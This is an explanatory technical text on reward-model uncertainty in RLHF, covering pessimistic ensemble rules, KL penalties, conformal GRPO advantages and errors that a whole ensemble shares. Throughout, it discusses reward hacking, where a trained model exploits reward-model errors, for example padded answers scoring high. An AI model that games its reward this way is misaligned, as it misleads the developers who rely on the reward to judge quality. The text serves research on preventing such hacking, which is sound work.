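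The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is 1, using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raises the data's part of the limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of ln M (R² = 0.992), but ln M itself fitted almost as well (0.990). Growth in proportion to M or √M clearly did not fit the data. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were reversed at random. All these tests involved selecting or reweighting existing responses, and nobody has yet checked the formula in reinforcement learning or with human labels.

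The limit on the gain levels off but never falls, so it doesn't explain why too much optimisation makes responses worse. In the proof, the proxy reward is the posterior mean of the true reward, which already accounts for limited data. If that posterior mean is correct, the true reward equals the predicted reward on average, however strong the optimisation. The decline must therefore come from proxies that aren't correct posterior means, and no reward model in practice is a correct one.

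### When the best fit fails

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that choosing the response with the highest maximum-likelihood reward can lose at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, however many comparisons there are. A pessimistic method, which marks down responses with little data, has a loss that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Both results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the data cover the good responses well enough.

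More data can fail to help when it covers the wrong responses. Suppose people compare responses A and B 10,000 times but compare C with A only once, and C's true reward is 1 point below A's. C has a 27% chance of winning that vote. If it does, maximum likelihood gives C the highest reward that the model allows, so the developer chooses C. The average loss is 0.27 points, and another million comparisons of A and B would not reduce it. Choosing the response with the highest lower bound on its reward avoids the mistake, because one vote leaves C's reward very uncertain and so its lower bound is low.

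Using a posterior mean would usually avoid it too, if the prior treats C as an ordinary response, because one vote can't move the estimate far. So the theorem is a strong argument against using the best fit alone, but a weaker one for using an estimate below the posterior mean.

### Inverse reward design

The idea of treating a reward as uncertain evidence is older than its use in language models. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered reward functions that engineers write by hand for robots. An engineer usually tests a written reward in a few environments and keeps it if the robot behaves well there. The written reward is then evidence about the reward the engineer intended:

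P(intended reward given written reward) ∝ P(written reward given intended reward and test environments) × P(intended reward)

In their example, the engineer has grass and dirt paths in mind, but the robot later encounters lava. The test environments had no lava, so any value for lava in the written reward would have led to the same behaviour there. The posterior for lava's value is therefore very wide, and a robot that plans for the bad possibilities goes around it. A reward model fitted to comparisons has the same problem with any kind of response that the comparisons don't include.

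### Formulas for pessimism

A developer with an ensemble of reward models must combine their rewards into one. The usual rules are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The last two are pessimistic because they lower the reward when the members disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that one formula connects all three rules.

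Imagine an opponent who can replace the distribution p of a response's reward with a worse distribution Q, but pays b times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

effective reward = minimum over Q of [ average reward under Q + b × KL(Q from p) ]

The opponent's best choice shifts probability towards low rewards:

Q(r) = p(r) × e^(−r/b) / C, where C is the average of e^(−r/b) under p

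Taking logarithms gives ln(Q/p) = −r/b − ln C. Averaging this over Q gives the KL divergence, so the opponent's payment is −(average reward under Q) − b ln C. Adding the average reward under Q cancels the first term and leaves:

effective reward = −b × ln( average of e^(−r/b) )

As b grows, the opponent can change less and the formula approaches the mean. As b approaches zero, it approaches the minimum. If the reward has a normal distribution, the average of e^(−r/b) is e^(−mean/b + variance/(2b²)), and the effective reward is exactly:

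mean − variance / (2b)

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2b). Hahami and colleagues use the same b here as in the KL penalty, so the developer doesn't have to choose another setting, but they note that the two values could differ.

Suppose response A has a mean reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and response B has a mean of 2.4 with a standard deviation of 1.5. At b = 1 the effective rewards are 1.88 for A and 1.28 for B, so A ranks higher. At b = 10 they are 1.99 and 2.29, so B ranks higher. The ranking changes at b = 2.5.

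Ensembles are usually small, so the penalty is unreliable. With five members, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. At b = 1, B's effective reward could easily be anywhere between 0.5 and 2.1, so chance could put it above A's. The minimum has a different flaw. It falls as the ensemble grows. With normally distributed rewards, it averages 1.2 standard deviations below the mean for five members and 1.9 below for twenty.

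The normal formula can also give absurd results. Suppose eight members of an ensemble give a response a reward of 3 and two give it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the sample variance is 2.84.

| b | Exact formula | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −3.49 |

At b = 0.25 the normal formula gives a value far below −1, the lowest reward that any member gave. At b = 1 its value is too high, because it doesn't account for the disagreement being all on the low side. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, because a single low reward can dominate the exact formula.

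This caution does not follow from probability theory alone. Averaging the usual training objective over the possible rewards gives the mean. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version, in which e^(r/b) stands for the probability that a response counts as optimal. Averaging over the uncertain reward then gives b × ln(average of e^(r/b)), which for a normal distribution is mean + variance/(2b). At b = 1, A would get 2.13 and B would get 3.53, so uncertainty raises the score. A developer who subtracts the variance instead chooses to do so, either because the posterior may be wrong or because bad responses matter more than good ones.

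### Experiments with cautious training

Coste and colleagues, who introduced the three rules for ensembles in 2024, found that the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year, but their paper's title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein's team also found that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

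Newer methods change how strongly the language model responds to each reward. In Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the KL penalty depends on the variance of the reward. Training maximises the average of:

reward − variance × ln(new probability / original probability)

Doubling a response's probability adds 0.69 times its variance to the penalty, or 0.17 points for A and 1.56 for B. The same increase in probability therefore takes a much higher reward when the reward is uncertain than when it is well established.

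Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2 80 times with this method and 80 times with an ordinary penalty. The reward was the mean of ten reward models, and a larger reward model scored the results. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of the trained models were worse than the original, compared with 5% with this method. The average scores, 0.31 and 0.34, were not significantly different, so this method reduced bad outcomes without visibly lowering average quality.

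It's less clear that the benefit comes from using the variance. Any stronger penalty keeps a model closer to the original, which by itself makes training runs more alike. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary penalty that is equally strong on average, so it can't separate the benefit of penalising uncertain responses from the benefit of staying closer to the original model.

The researchers also tried six combinations of other language models and reward sources. The risk of ending up worse than the original fell in all six, from a range of 18–48% to a range of 6–41%. In these tests, a prompted language model gave each response a range of plausible ratings. Training used a random value from that range, and the midpoint counted as the truth. The ratings used in training were therefore correct on average by design, whereas the errors behind overoptimisation are often consistently in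 one direction.

Pan and colleagues apply their conformal intervals to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. A response's advantage, which determines how strongly training favours it, is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's mean. In their example, a group of four responses has a mean reward of 9. A padded answer mistakenly gets 20, while a good, brief answer gets 8. The padded answer's advantage is +1.66 and the good answer's is −0.15, so training pushes the model towards padding.

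Their remedy converts the width of each interval into a noise variance and gives noisy rewards less weight:

advantage = [ signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance) ] × (reward − group mean) / √(signal variance)

The signal variance is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 4 for each of the others. The group's variance is 44, so the signal variance is 16, and the padded answer's advantage falls to +0.38. But the good answer's advantage is now −0.20, slightly worse than before, because the mistaken reward of 20 still raises the group mean. A weighted mean would correct this.

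Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they tested only how well the reward model predicts ratings. On the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals, the model explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation in ratings on three datasets, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best alternatives. These improvements are small and were measured only on familiar data.

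### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

All these methods depend on the uncertainty being high where the reward is wrong. They fail when an ensemble's members make the same mistake, inherited from their shared pretrained model.

Suppose a long, empty answer deserves a reward of 0, but every member overrates it by about 3 points, with individual errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean is about 3 and the variance is 0.09, so at b = 1 pessimism lowers the reward by only 0.045. Removing the error would require lowering b to 0.015, which would also take 75 points from response B in the earlier example. Pessimism may even make shared errors matter more, because training that avoids disagreement will tend to find overrated responses that all the members agree on.

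Gleave and Irving suggested making the members of an ensemble more varied by pretraining them separately. This is expensive, and models that learn from similar text and the same human labels could still make many of the same mistakes. An ensemble may also be little more accurate than a single reward model. In experiments by Duan and colleagues on a 2-billion-parameter model, an ensemble scored 65.2% on RewardBench and a single reward model scored 64.5%. With ten times as much training data, the ensemble scored 67.0% and the single model 68.2%.

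Duan and colleagues try to remove the faulty features instead of detecting disagreement about them. In a test where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for theirs. They also used a larger version of their reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1, as judge, preferred the trained model in 50% of comparisons and the original in 22%. Two human experts each judged 50 pairs and on average preferred the trained model in 51% and the original in 31%. This is good evidence that the training improved the model, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian part was responsible, because these comparisons did not include a model trained on an ordinary reward.

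A limit on KL divergence is cruder, but it doesn't depend on detecting errors. It restricts every departure from the original model, including those towards responses that all the reward models overrate. It also restricts real improvements, so it can't replace better rewards. New human labels on the trained model's own responses are probably the best remedy, since people can notice a mistake that every reward model in the ensemble makes. Some researchers send uncertain cases to a stronger automated judge, but cases where the ensemble agrees on a wrong score would not be sent.

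### The cost of caution

A pessimistic developer gives up some good responses. If C, the response with only one vote, were really 1 point better than A, a developer using a lower bound would still reject it and lose that point. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge the same trade-off for their method. Ordinary training may do better when the estimated rewards are close to the true ones.

The loss from pessimism also depends on whether errors are independent. In the example with A and B, choosing A at b = 1 gives up 0.4 points on average, and B has a 60% chance of being the better response. Suppose the developer faces 1,000 such choices. If the errors are independent, always choosing A loses about 400 points, with a standard deviation of only 50, so pessimism is almost certainly a mistake. If the same error affects every choice, for instance because B's style is always overrated, the average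 loss is still 400 points but the standard deviation is about 1,580. Always choosing B would then have a 40% chance of being worse overall, possibly by a wide margin. Pessimism is therefore most useful against errors that affect many responses at once, provided the ensemble's members disagree about those responses.
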